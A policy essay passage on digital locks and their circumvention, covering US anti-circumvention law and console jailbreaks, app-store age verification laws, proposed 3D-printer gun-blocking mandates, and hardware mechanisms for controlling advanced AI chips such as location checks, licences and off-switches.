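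Game consoles are not on that list, so an American can lawfully put his own software on his router but not on his PlayStation. As Hawking explains, a console's owner may bypass the lock only to repair or replace the optical drive, and must then restore any protection he disabled.

The exemptions also cover only the act of breaking the lock. They don't allow anyone to sell tools for doing it, so a person who is allowed to jailbreak his television may struggle to find a lawful seller of those tools.

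Phones and consoles offer a rough test of how much the ban matters. The Librarian first exempted phone jailbreaking in 2010 and has never exempted console jailbreaking. If the ban greatly reduced the supply of jailbreaks, phones should have more of them than consoles do. By 2026 the opposite was true, since hackers kept jailbreaking the PlayStation 5 while owners of recent iPhones waited for a jailbreak. This suggests that engineering and motive matter more than the ban, but the two kinds of device differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that the ban has no effect.

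### Hotz and Bowser

Sony sued George Hotz in January 2011, partly under Section 1201, days after he published the PlayStation 3's root key. A federal judge ordered him to stop distributing his work and to hand over his storage devices. The two sides settled within three months. Hotz admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent injunction against hacking Sony's products.

The lawsuit stopped one of the best-known hackers from working on the PlayStation, but it also led the hacker collective Anonymous to attack Sony's websites in protest in April. In October 2012 other people leaked another set of keys, which helped hackers open newer versions of the console's firmware.

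Gary Bowser, a Canadian, received a far heavier punishment. He worked for Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices and software for running copied games on the Nintendo Switch. After his arrest in the Dominican Republic in 2020, he pleaded guilty in the United States to two charges over circumvention devices, and in February 2022 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He also had to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and agreed to pay another $10 million to settle its civil lawsuit. Prosecutors charged two other men, but neither was in US custody at the time of Bowser's sentencing.

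This prosecution reduced supply more than Sony's lawsuit did, because Team Xecuter was a business with products to ship. The case closed the leading seller, and its modchips largely disappeared from sale. But by 2021 people could buy clones made in China, and in 2023 hobbyists began using Picofly, free software that turns a microcontroller board costing a few dollars into a Switch modchip. Within about three years of the case, the parts were cheaper than before.

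The earlier formula for console bans, v > c + p·L, helps explain both results if p and L stand for the chance and size of a legal penalty. For a seller like Team Xecuter, p is substantial, because customers must be able to find the business, which means the police can find it too. For someone who solders a chip into his own console at home, p is close to zero. A ban on circumvention can therefore make jailbreaking less convenient for years, but it can't withdraw a method people already know.

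Even suing may become harder. Hawking compares console makers with the record industry, which could sue Napster, the music-sharing service, more easily than it could sue grandmothers and children. If AI lets many more people find flaws, console makers will have fewer obvious people to sue.

### Age checks by app stores

More recently, legislators have tried to protect children through the few companies that control phones. Utah passed the first such law for app stores in March 2025, and Texas followed that May. Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas* reports that the Texas law requires app stores to verify each user's age by "commercially reasonable methods" and link a minor's account to a parent's. The minor then needs the parent's permission to download an app or buy anything inside one. Developers must give their apps age ratings, and they can ask the store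 for a signal showing the user's age range.

A federal court blocked the Texas law shortly before it was due to take effect in January 2026. The regional appeals court lifted the block. In July, ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had declined to restore it. Texas can therefore enforce the law while the case continues.

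California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a device's operating system to ask for the user's birth date or age when someone sets up an account. The system then sends apps a signal that gives only the user's age bracket. Linuxiac's *California Bill Adds Open-Source Carve-Out to Age Verification Rules* describes this arrangement. Users may have to reveal less than under the Texas law because the act doesn't require anyone to show a document, but a false birth date defeats the age check.

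In principle, these laws have an advantage over a console lock, because the person they restrict is often not the device's owner. A parent who bought the phone usually wants the check to work, as a bank does with its security module. The Fifth Circuit appeals court (2026) described the Texas law as a way to help parents "direct and supervise" their children's downloads. A parent who disagrees can consent to everything or enter an adult's age, in which case the law does very little.

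A determined teenager can get around device controls in other ways. He can borrow an adult's account or use a service's website instead of its app. On many Android phones he can install apps from outside the official store. On a computer he can install Linux, which California now seems likely to exempt from its rules.

That exemption is in a second California bill, AB 1856, and covers anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, change and redistribute it. CyberInsider reports that the Senate passed the bill 39–0 and the Assembly 69–0 in late August 2026, after Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had raised concerns. At that point, it still needed the governor's signature.

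The exemption is sensible because a duty to ask for ages has little effect in software that anyone may rewrite. ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026) points out that the scheme assumes an identifiable operator whom the state can hold accountable. Apple is such an operator, but a scattered group of volunteers may not be. Valve's gaming system, SteamOS, falls in between because it is based on Linux but includes Valve's own store. Tom's Hardware's *California moves to exempt Linux from its upcoming age verification law* suggests that the store could bring SteamOS under the law.

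Services could close this loophole by refusing any device that sends no age signal, as some banks refuse phones that fail Android's attestation. But adults who use Linux would then lose access too, so the exemption would not protect them in practice.

Some evidence suggests that companies comply. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED*, a law firm's note, reports that Apple and Google built new tools to pass on age signals before the Texas law's original start date. App developers were less ready. According to Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026), many companies had set their preparations aside when the court blocked the law.

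Good evidence about evasion will take longer, because Texas has been able to enforce its law only since about the end of May 2026, and California's hasn't started. Britain's experience is a rough guide. When British websites with adult content had to start checking ages in July 2025, apps that disguise a user's location quickly rose to the top of Apple's download chart there. Disguising a location helps less when the phone reports the user's age, so checks in the operating system may be harder to evade than checks by websites.

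### Printers that refuse to print gun parts

The laws on 3D printers are more ambitious because most of these printers have no comparable lock for the law to rely on. A 3D printer makes an object from a digital design, usually by laying down thin layers of melted plastic. A program called a slicer turns the design into G-code, a list of movements, and the printer's firmware carries them out. Owners can often choose their own slicer and replace the firmware.

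Supporters of the New York law want to stop people who can't legally buy a gun from making one at home. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York*, gives children and people with felony convictions as examples. These guns have no serial numbers, so the police find them hard to trace.

New York passed its law as part of the state budget. The law will ban selling or delivering a printer there unless it has "blocking technology", which must check every design and refuse to print a gun or certain gun parts. The New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026) defines a printer broadly enough to include computer-controlled machines that carve an object from a block. The state may also build a library of gun designs, including scans of guns the police have seized, for companies developing the software (Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* reproduces this part).

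California's governor signed a similar law, AB 2047, in September, but the legislature had greatly weakened it. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the whole law depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Became law | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Who first judges whether blocking is feasible | a working group of state agencies and outside experts | ASTM International, by publishing a standard |
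| When the sales ban could start | 2029 or later | up to three years after the state finds a suitable standard |
| What happens if blocking isn't feasible | the requirement waits until the group decides that it is | the state may stop looking after 1 July 2029 |
| Main exception | gunsmiths with state and federal licences | printers used only to make props for entertainment |

If ASTM published a standard in time for California's first check in July 2027, and officials then took all the time the law allows, the ban would start in July 2030. A standard published just before the 2029 deadline could delay the ban until 2032. Like the Chip Security Act, both laws order a result and leave someone else to work out the mechanism. Kerry Stevenson, who writes about 3D printing, thinks no reliable mechanism is possible. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026)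 predicts that ASTM will never issue a standard and that the law is "effectively neutered".

### Recognising a gun from its shape

Stevenson may be too sure of this. Lieb quotes an employee of Physna, which makes software for comparing shapes, who calls the technology mature and ready for this use. The software would compare each design with the library and reject any close match. Physna stands to gain from such laws, but searching for similar shapes is an established technique, and it would probably catch an unaltered copy of a popular gun design.

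Supporters can also point to banknotes. Many colour copiers and some image-editing programs refuse to copy modern notes because they recognise patterns that central banks put on them. But a central bank designs its own notes, so it can add these patterns. Fabbaloo's *EFF Criticizes Proposed US Laws Mandating Software Controls on 3D Printers* contrasts money, which has a fixed design, with gun parts, which can take many shapes. Someone who designs a gun part also has good reason to leave out anything a machine could recognise.

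A detector could also block innocent objects. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that an S-shaped wall hanger could resemble a part that makes a pistol fire automatically. Even a low error rate would matter, because almost all printing is innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people submit a million designs a day, ten of them for gun parts, and that a detector catches 90% of the gun parts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else. It would stop nine gun parts and about 1,000 harmless objects, so more than 99% of its blocks would be mistakes.

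The gun maker could also keep altering the design until a version passed. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, he would have a 90% chance of success within 22 attempts (1 − 0.9^22). He could then share the file, and anyone could print it until the detector could recognise it. That would be a copyable break that didn't require anyone to modify the printer's firmware.

### How a printer's owner could leave the system

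An owner might not need to fool the detector. *Why Proposed “Blocking Technologies” for 3D Printers Are a Terrible Idea*, a March 2026 blog post, points out that people can do every step from design to finished object with open-source software and easily available parts. An owner could replace the firmware, build a printer, buy one in another state, or keep using one he already has. The sales bans don't cover printers people already own, and Lieb reports an industry estimate that there were more than 3 million printers worldwide.

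To make blocking effective, a manufacturer would have to stop owners from replacing the firmware. The laws would then lead manufacturers to add something like a console's chain of trust to a product that has mostly lacked one, and owners would have the usual reasons to attack it.

An earlier California draft addressed this by making it a misdemeanour to disable or get around the blocking. EFF objected that this would effectively criminalise all third-party firmware for printers. The final law contains no such crime. Section 1201 might still apply if an owner had to break a digital lock to change the firmware. Section 1201's current exemptions let people get around a printer's restrictions on which materials it will use, but not on what it will print.

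Neither ban is in force yet, so nobody can measure how many owners would evade it. Officials will also have to be careful about what they count as success, because recoveries of untraceable guns in California were falling before any printer had to block anything. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) gives state figures showing that recoveries from crimes fell 17% in 2025 and 37% since 2021. Gun homicides in the state fell 19% in 2025, so much of that year's decline in recoveries may reflect less gun crime. Lieb reports that police nationwide recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the federal report doesn't separate printed guns from those assembled from kits.

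### When stopping ordinary users is enough

Defenders of these laws can accept that experts will get around them. Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, explains that defenders are relying on inconvenience, since laws have often changed behaviour by removing the easiest option. The Wii provides some support for this. Free software for unlocking the console had been available for years, yet only a small share of owners had installed the best-known program, which suggests that most people keep a device as they bought it.

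How much a block on printing guns reduces harm depends on who causes the harm. Suppose 1,000 people would print guns if it were easy, and the block stops 900 casual users but none of the 100 most determined. If each person would have made one gun, the block cuts the total by 90%. But if each determined user makes 20 to sell, while casual users would still have made one each, the total falls only from 2,900 to 2,000, or by 31%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a block can stop most users and still leave most of the harm. The determined users could also sell guns to some of the people the block stopped.

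Age checks suit this argument better. A teenager who gets around one usually affects only their own phone, so the check still protects other children. Parents have long been able to turn on parental controls, but they had to know about them and find the right menu. The California law adds a question about age during setup, which reaches parents who would never have looked. If 80% of parents answered truthfully, apps on most children's devices would receive a correct age signal, even if some teenagers got around the check.

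For guns, the argument is reasonable but weaker. A curious 15-year-old with a new printer may well give up when it blocks a design, but someone who makes guns for a living probably won't. Moms Demand Action's *Leading the Way* supports AB 2047 by pointing to recent cases in which California police found printed guns and printing equipment while investigating people with felony convictions. Those cases show that the problem is real, but not whether a blocked print would have stopped such people. It seems less likely to stop people who already own printing equipment than beginners.

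### What law-abiding owners lose

The burden falls largely on people the laws aren't meant to stop. Section 1201 has had this problem the longest. In *Advancing Innovation*, NTIA, the US agency that advises on communications policy, regrets that the Copyright Office refused in 2024 to exempt repairs to the full range of commercial and industrial equipment. The office also refused most of a request to help archives preserve old video games. NTIA doubts that the reviews held every three years give officials enough power to fix the law's side effects, so a better list of exemptions may not fully solve the problem.

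Research is a more mixed case. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Copyright Office refused an exemption for people who test the safety of AI systems. But according to NTIA, much research into whether AI is trustworthy probably doesn't involve circumvention. The refusal may still discourage cautious researchers, since they could still face a lawsuit.

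Print blocking could do more damage to open-source work, which much of hobby 3D printing depends on. If printers could run only approved firmware, volunteers would have to persuade a manufacturer or the state to approve each change. Critics also expect the list of forbidden objects to grow, although neither state plans to go beyond weapons. Farrar mentions protest whistles and hard-to-find spare parts as possible additions. A company that sells expensive replacement parts would obviously want its designs on the list.

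Manufacturers could benefit too. In New York, EFF fears that established companies will dominate the working group and favour rules that lock in customers and keep out new competitors. The law makes this possible because it requires several kinds of expertise but doesn't reserve a place for makers of open-source printers. The same concern applies to phones, where age checks are one more task for which other companies must rely on Apple and Google.

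Yet such laws are practical because there are only a few firms to deal with. Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* reports that a group of prosecutors asked those three companies to add blocking to every printer they sell in the United States, without waiting for a law to require it. If large manufacturers agreed, most new buyers would get a printer with blocking, including buyers in states that never passed a law. People who build their own printers would not, and they are the ones best able to make a gun with a printer.

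## Would a lock in an AI chip last longer than one in a console?

Unlike a 3D printer, an advanced AI chip can't be built at home. If the few companies that design these chips put a lock in every new one, a developer who wanted the newest chips would have to accept the lock or break it. But that developer might own 10,000 chips and have a government's help, advantages that the people who broke console locks lacked.

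The proposed mechanisms restrict the owner to different degrees. A location check only reports where a chip is, while an expiring licence or an off-switch can stop it from working. Representative Foster, whose planned bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, had earlier told Reuters he wanted rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting up.

### Checking where a chip is

The location check is the closest of these mechanisms to wide use. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its unique private key and returns the signed number, and the server times the exchange. The number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

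Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no further away than

5 × 300 = 1,500 km

Light travels about two-thirds as fast in optical fibre as in a vacuum, or about 200 km per millisecond. If the signal went through fibre all the way, a 10-millisecond round trip allows 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables bend and every machine along the route adds some delay. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not on the mainland.

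A slow reply proves much less, because one that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shanghai or from a nearby chip with a busy connection. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that a regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden country unless the timing rules that out. An owner would then gain nothing by slowing the reply down, but an honest owner with a poor connection would have to prove the chip's location in some other way.

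Several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must lie where their circles overlap. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). One server could establish that a chip is within that distance from the speed of light alone only if the reply arrived in about half a millisecond. Precise checks therefore need either servers close to the chip or an estimate based on how fast internet traffic usually travels. An unusually fast connection could make the chip seem closer than it is in such an estimate, but the limit set by the speed of light would still hold.

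The timing also shows only where the key is, so if somebody copied the key out of the chip, another machine could answer in its place. A chip that signs its own location has to hold a private key, whereas a console needs only a public key to check signatures. This makes the chip similar to a pay-TV card, except that a thief who extracted one chip's key could impersonate only that chip.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a basic version of the check has already worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also points out a large gap, because the check works only after somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network. Until then, it gives no information about a chip in a crate or a warehouse.

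Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already performs a version of the check. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, customers install it themselves, and it locates a chip about as precisely as ordinary internet location services. On 30 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Commerce Department audits use its records. Three days later, Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

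### Licences that run out

A chip that needs a licence would slow down or stop when the licence ran out. O'Gara and colleagues divide such a system into three parts: the licence, a meter and a way to restrict the chip. A regulator signs a licence for a certain amount of computing. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built into it, counts down as it works, and restricts itself when the licensed amount is used up. Each licence names one chip and carries a serial number, so the owner can't use it twice or move it to another chip.

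Suppose 10,000 H100s train a model for 90 days, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second. If a licence allowed a chip 10^20 operations (an invented figure), the chip would use it up in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. Each chip would need about 31 licences to finish the job, and the regulator could stop the project by refusing any of them. Smaller licences would give the regulator more control but would make honest owners more vulnerable to delays.

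Intel already sells server processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence, so the basic idea works commercially. Metering is harder when the owner is hostile. The H100 can already count its operations, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that Nvidia designed the counters to find faults and that firmware can access them. Ansari considers this the cheapest kind of meter and the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat.

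### Thousands of off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading the lock over the whole chip. Each security block starts with no allowance when the chip powers up. It generates a random number, and a licensing authority must sign a licence for that exact number before the block lets the chip proceed. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as routing data. If enough blocks stay locked, the chip's results become useless.

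Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have enough room for protection against physical attacks, since smart cards and payment terminals use a lot of circuitry for it.

The design is meant to reverse the usual advantage of the attacker, who on a console may need only one mistake. Here he would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Suppose he had to defeat all 10,000 and succeeded 99.9% of the time with each. His chance of ending up with a working chip would be

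0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%

or about 1 in 22,000. However, the calculation assumes that each block fails independently. If all the blocks had the same design mistake, one discovery could defeat every block on every chip. The paper therefore recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography.

The authority's key would be another shared weakness. With a million chips, 1,000 blocks in each and two licences per block per day, the authority would sign 2 billion licences daily. The main design uses ECDSA, the signature method that Sony misused on the PlayStation 3. Engineers know how to avoid that mistake, but the chip's circuitry would not help if the key leaked in some other way. The paper suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips.

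### A sealed processor beside the chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a more adaptable system called flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" checks what the AI chip is doing, and a secure enclosure protects both the chip and the processor from tampering.

The guarantee processor could certify, for example, that a training run stayed below an agreed size. The developer would show the signed certificate to a regulator without revealing the model or its data. In the strongest version, everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the processor, so it could also block forbidden uses. The agreed parties could change the rules later only if enough of them approved.

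Petrie and Aarne wanted such a system ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies were planning. They estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add it to leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI work. On those figures, if a manufacturer began at the end of 2026, its unprotected chips would stop being useful for that work between 2030 and 2034. Adding the processor to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker could probably separate it from them more easily.

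### How close the mechanisms are to working

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by the most advanced publicly documented version of each. A "near-term" mechanism is one that engineers could build without fundamental research, while one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location check in software | show that a chip is within some distance | near-term |
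| Meter on the chip | count the operations it performs | requires R&D |
| Licence that the chip enforces | restrict a chip after an agreed amount of work | requires R&D |
| flexHEG | certify how somebody used a chip | requires R&D |
| Built-in off-switches | stop a chip that has no current licence | requires R&D |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | prevent any one party from starting a large run alone | speculative |

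A government regulating its own companies can do without most of these mechanisms, because it can demand the companies' records and prosecute anyone who lies. Two rival governments that sign a treaty have no court that can do this, so they have a greater need for chips that can prove what their owners did. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties most need are also the least developed.

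Estimates of how long the location check would take differ partly because people want it to withstand different opponents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years, and doubted that the H100's defence against reinstalling old firmware was secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald, writing about export controls a year later, thought it could be done in about one year. They require only that the check make evasion more expensive, not that it make evasion impossible.

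### Three levels of attacker

The least dangerous attackers Ansari describes are companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. They would mostly attack the software, and chip makers can in principle stop them with existing methods, such as a properly enforced chain of trust. Well-funded groups outside government, working from countries that tolerate them, could also attack selected chips physically with equipment already on sale. States can use specialised laboratories to take a chip apart and alter it.

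Even a state would find it hard to repeat this on thousands of chips. Ansari calls that economically implausible and worries more about sabotage during design or manufacture, which could weaken a whole production run at once.

How long a lock in an AI chip lasted would depend on how long it took to alter each chip. If altering one took a day, a single set of equipment would need 27 years for 10,000 chips, but 50 sets would finish in 200 days, and a state could probably afford them. If each chip instead had 10,000 separate off-switches that took a minute each to alter, one chip would take a week, and the same 50 sets would need almost four years to unlock all 10,000 chips. These times are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones until somebody builds a prototype.

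O'Gara and colleagues add that equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper. Much of the research on defences is about small devices such as smart cards. An AI chip uses hundreds of watts, so an enclosure that keeps attackers out must also let a lot of heat escape.

### Detecting tampering and responding to it

Tamper evidence, such as a broken seal, lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that somebody has interfered with a device, though the device may still work. With a tamper response, the device reacts to the interference, for example by erasing its keys or permanently disabling itself.

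Ansari argues that AI chips need tamper evidence more than perfect protection, and compares this with nuclear inspections, which aim to make cheating detectable. Petrie and Aarne agree when a rule covers what owners have already done, but they think a chip must also respond to tampering when the rule is a promise about future use. A government that has decided to abandon a treaty won't care about leaving broken seals behind unless breaking them destroys the chips.

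Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 has a Level 2 certificate under the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, and Level 4, the highest, requires the device to respond to tampering. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating, none of them an AI chip.

An automatic response can also destroy a chip by mistake. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, the owner of a 10,000-chip cluster would replace 45 a year. If the response wrongly destroyed one chip in 1,000 each year, the owner would lose ten more, which might be acceptable. If it destroyed one in 100, the owner would lose 100 more and would probably refuse to buy such chips. A response also needs power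 while the chip is in storage or on its way to a customer.

Tamper evidence avoids these problems but works only if someone inspects the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing chips at random and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or another official site. If an owner had secretly moved 5% of a large stock, 50 random requests would have a 92% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95^50).

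This works only for chips on the regulator's list. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors who concentrated on known sites missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Inspectors can also be deceived about what they inspect. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers put serial-number stickers on dummy servers and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

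### How AI chips differ from consoles

| | Game console | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Number | often tens of millions or more of one model | far fewer |
| Value of one unit | hundreds of dollars | tens of thousands of dollars |
| Likely attacker | hobbyists and sellers of modchips | companies and states |
| Usual location | private homes | data centres, some open to inspectors |
| Updates and support | owner can play many games without them | owner usually wants them, but a large developer can do some of the work itself |
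| How a break spreads | publicly, among many owners | possibly in secret, among one owner's chips |

The small number of AI chips makes them easier to register and inspect. Their price also keeps out many of the people who used to break console locks. Hobbyists can ruin a few consoles while learning how they work, but ruining three AI chips could cost more than $100,000. Someone who rents computing time over the internet can't open the chip.

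AI chips also become outdated sooner than consoles. O'Gara and colleagues assume a useful life of about three years, or a new generation every two. If the manufacturer fixes known flaws in each generation, attackers have to start again. A lock that held for four years might protect a chip for most of the time it mattered. Many of the locks in Steil's table failed within a year, but the Xbox One's would have lasted more than long enough. A boot ROM flaw found early would still leave every chip already sold permanently open to attack.

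Inspections and the threat of losing the manufacturer's support work less well against the owners an export control is meant to stop. A smuggler won't invite inspectors, and a country outside an agreement can refuse them. Owners of smuggled chips may lose the manufacturer's support, but they can keep using software that already works, and a large AI developer has engineers who can maintain it.

The biggest difference is probably in how a break spreads. Console hackers usually publish their methods, so the manufacturer learns that its lock has failed. A company with 10,000 AI chips could use a break on all of them and tell nobody. The time to the first public break would then be a poor measure of how long the lock had lasted, as it already is for iPhones that spyware companies can open.

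### What breaking a chip's lock would be worth

The earlier cost formula shows why the same lock would be more likely to be broken on an AI chip than on a console. Breaking the lock pays for itself only once it has been done on F / (v − c) devices, where F is the research cost, v is the gain per device and c is the cost per device.

Suppose the research needed to break a lock costs $50 million and the method then spreads as a free download. If each console owner gains $50, a million of them must use it before their combined gains cover that cost. If unlocking an AI chip is worth $30,000 to its owner, only 1,667 chips are needed, and one company might own that many. These figures are illustrative.

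The result changes if every chip needs laboratory work. For 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each to unlock, the total gain is $300 million.

| Work needed on each chip | Total cost, including research | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 million | yes, after 1,667 chips |
| $20,000 | $250 million | yes, after 5,000 chips |
| $40,000 | $450 million | no, at any number |

Microsoft wanted to make it cost about $600 per console to break the Xbox's lock. Breaking a lock on AI chips might have to cost tens of thousands of dollars per chip, even to deter an attacker who cared only about money.

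A state might care about more than money. If it valued each unlocked chip at $200,000 because it couldn't get enough computing power elsewhere, the $40,000 method would bring $2 billion of benefit for $450 million. The cost would then no longer deter the state, and the lock would have to rely on how long the work took.

But v can't be much higher than the price of getting the same computing power another way. The off-switch paper's main attacker is a secret $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If it unlocked 10,000, it could spend $100,000 on each, about twice the highest price implied by the smuggling estimates for 2024. As long as unlocked chips were available at such prices, buying them would make more sense than breaking the lock. A new lock might therefore go unbroken for years because people could buy older chips without it, and face its first serious attacks only after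 those chips became scarce or obsolete.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to control what people do with its processors. In 2021 graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned money by running a particular calculation over and over on the cards. Nvidia introduced a limit that recognised this work and slowed it down without affecting games. It also sold separate cards for mining. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* quotes the company's aim of getting "more GeForce cards at better prices into the hands of gamers".

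- **February 2021.** The limit first appeared on the RTX 3060, according to Harmer (2022), in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*. Nvidia then defeated this version itself by accidentally releasing a driver without the limit.
- **May 2021.** Nvidia extended a revised limit to more of its cards.
- **August 2021.** The mining software company NiceHash found a way to restore about 70% of full mining speed.
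- **Early 2022.** Hackers stole about a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including source code, and threatened to publish a way around the limit, as TechPowerUp reported at the time. A supposed unlocking program also appeared, but it was malware.
- **7 May 2022.** NiceHash announced software that restored full speed. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) lists only two models in the series that it didn't fully unlock.

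The limit lasted about 14 months, but miners could bypass much of it after six. A miner only had to download software to do so, so c was almost zero, and every unlocked card earned more money each day. NiceHash had a business reason to do the research and give away the result.

The limit may still have done some good. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) noted that card prices had been falling since at least the start of that year, so the full unlock came when the shortage was already easing. Four months after the unlock, Ethereum stopped using mining. It is hard to tell how many cards the limit kept for gamers, since miners could also buy the slower cards.

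This precedent is worrying for AI because it involved the same company and closely related chips. But Nvidia had sold the cards to huge numbers of private owners and had not required them to renew a licence. The limit also had to distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, and a rule that allowed small AI projects but blocked large ones might have the same problem. Ansari cites programs that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested them against owners who disguised their work. A licence that counted all operations wouldn't need to distinguish between kinds of work, but it would also burden people doing weather forecasts or medical research.

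### Who would hold the switch

Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in. A criminal or a hostile government that took over a licensing system might be able to stop chips in hospitals, banks and laboratories all at once.

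The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check is not a backdoor, because the owner would control the software and could see what it did. The check would use the same secure connections that owners already use to manage their chips. This is a good answer for location checks, but not for off-switches, which exist to stop a chip against its owner's wishes.

The off-switch paper proposes other safeguards. Licences could last for days, so that a short network failure wouldn't stop anybody's work. Several organisations would have to cooperate to sign a licence. They would keep spare copies of their keys in different places because losing every copy would disable the chips for good, though each spare is another copy that could be stolen.

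Privacy depends on what information leaves the chip. A location check reveals where a company keeps its chips, while a meter could reveal how much computing a secret project uses. A flexHEG certificate could reveal only that the owner had followed a rule. O'Gara and colleagues would also limit monitoring to the most powerful hardware. They cite an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centres. Most people would never own one, although many would use services that depended on them.

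People may reject a lock even if it works. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls while letting authorised officials listen. It was never widely used, partly because people objected that it threatened privacy and partly because the technology had weaknesses.

Foreign governments have similar worries about American AI chips. In 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip, citing claims by "US AI experts" that the company's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). The regulator may have mistaken American proposals for existing features, but its suspicion would be reasonable if Congress made such features compulsory.

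Sharing control among governments might help, but if five of them had to approve every licence, any one could stop everybody's chips. If three of the five were enough, those three could shut out the other two. Petrie and Aarne would also publish the guarantee processor's design, so that each country could compare it with randomly chosen chips and look for hidden functions. That could work for countries that had agreed on the rules together. It would reassure a buyer under an export control less, because the buyer might find no hidden functions and still object to the published one that lets Washington turn the chip off.
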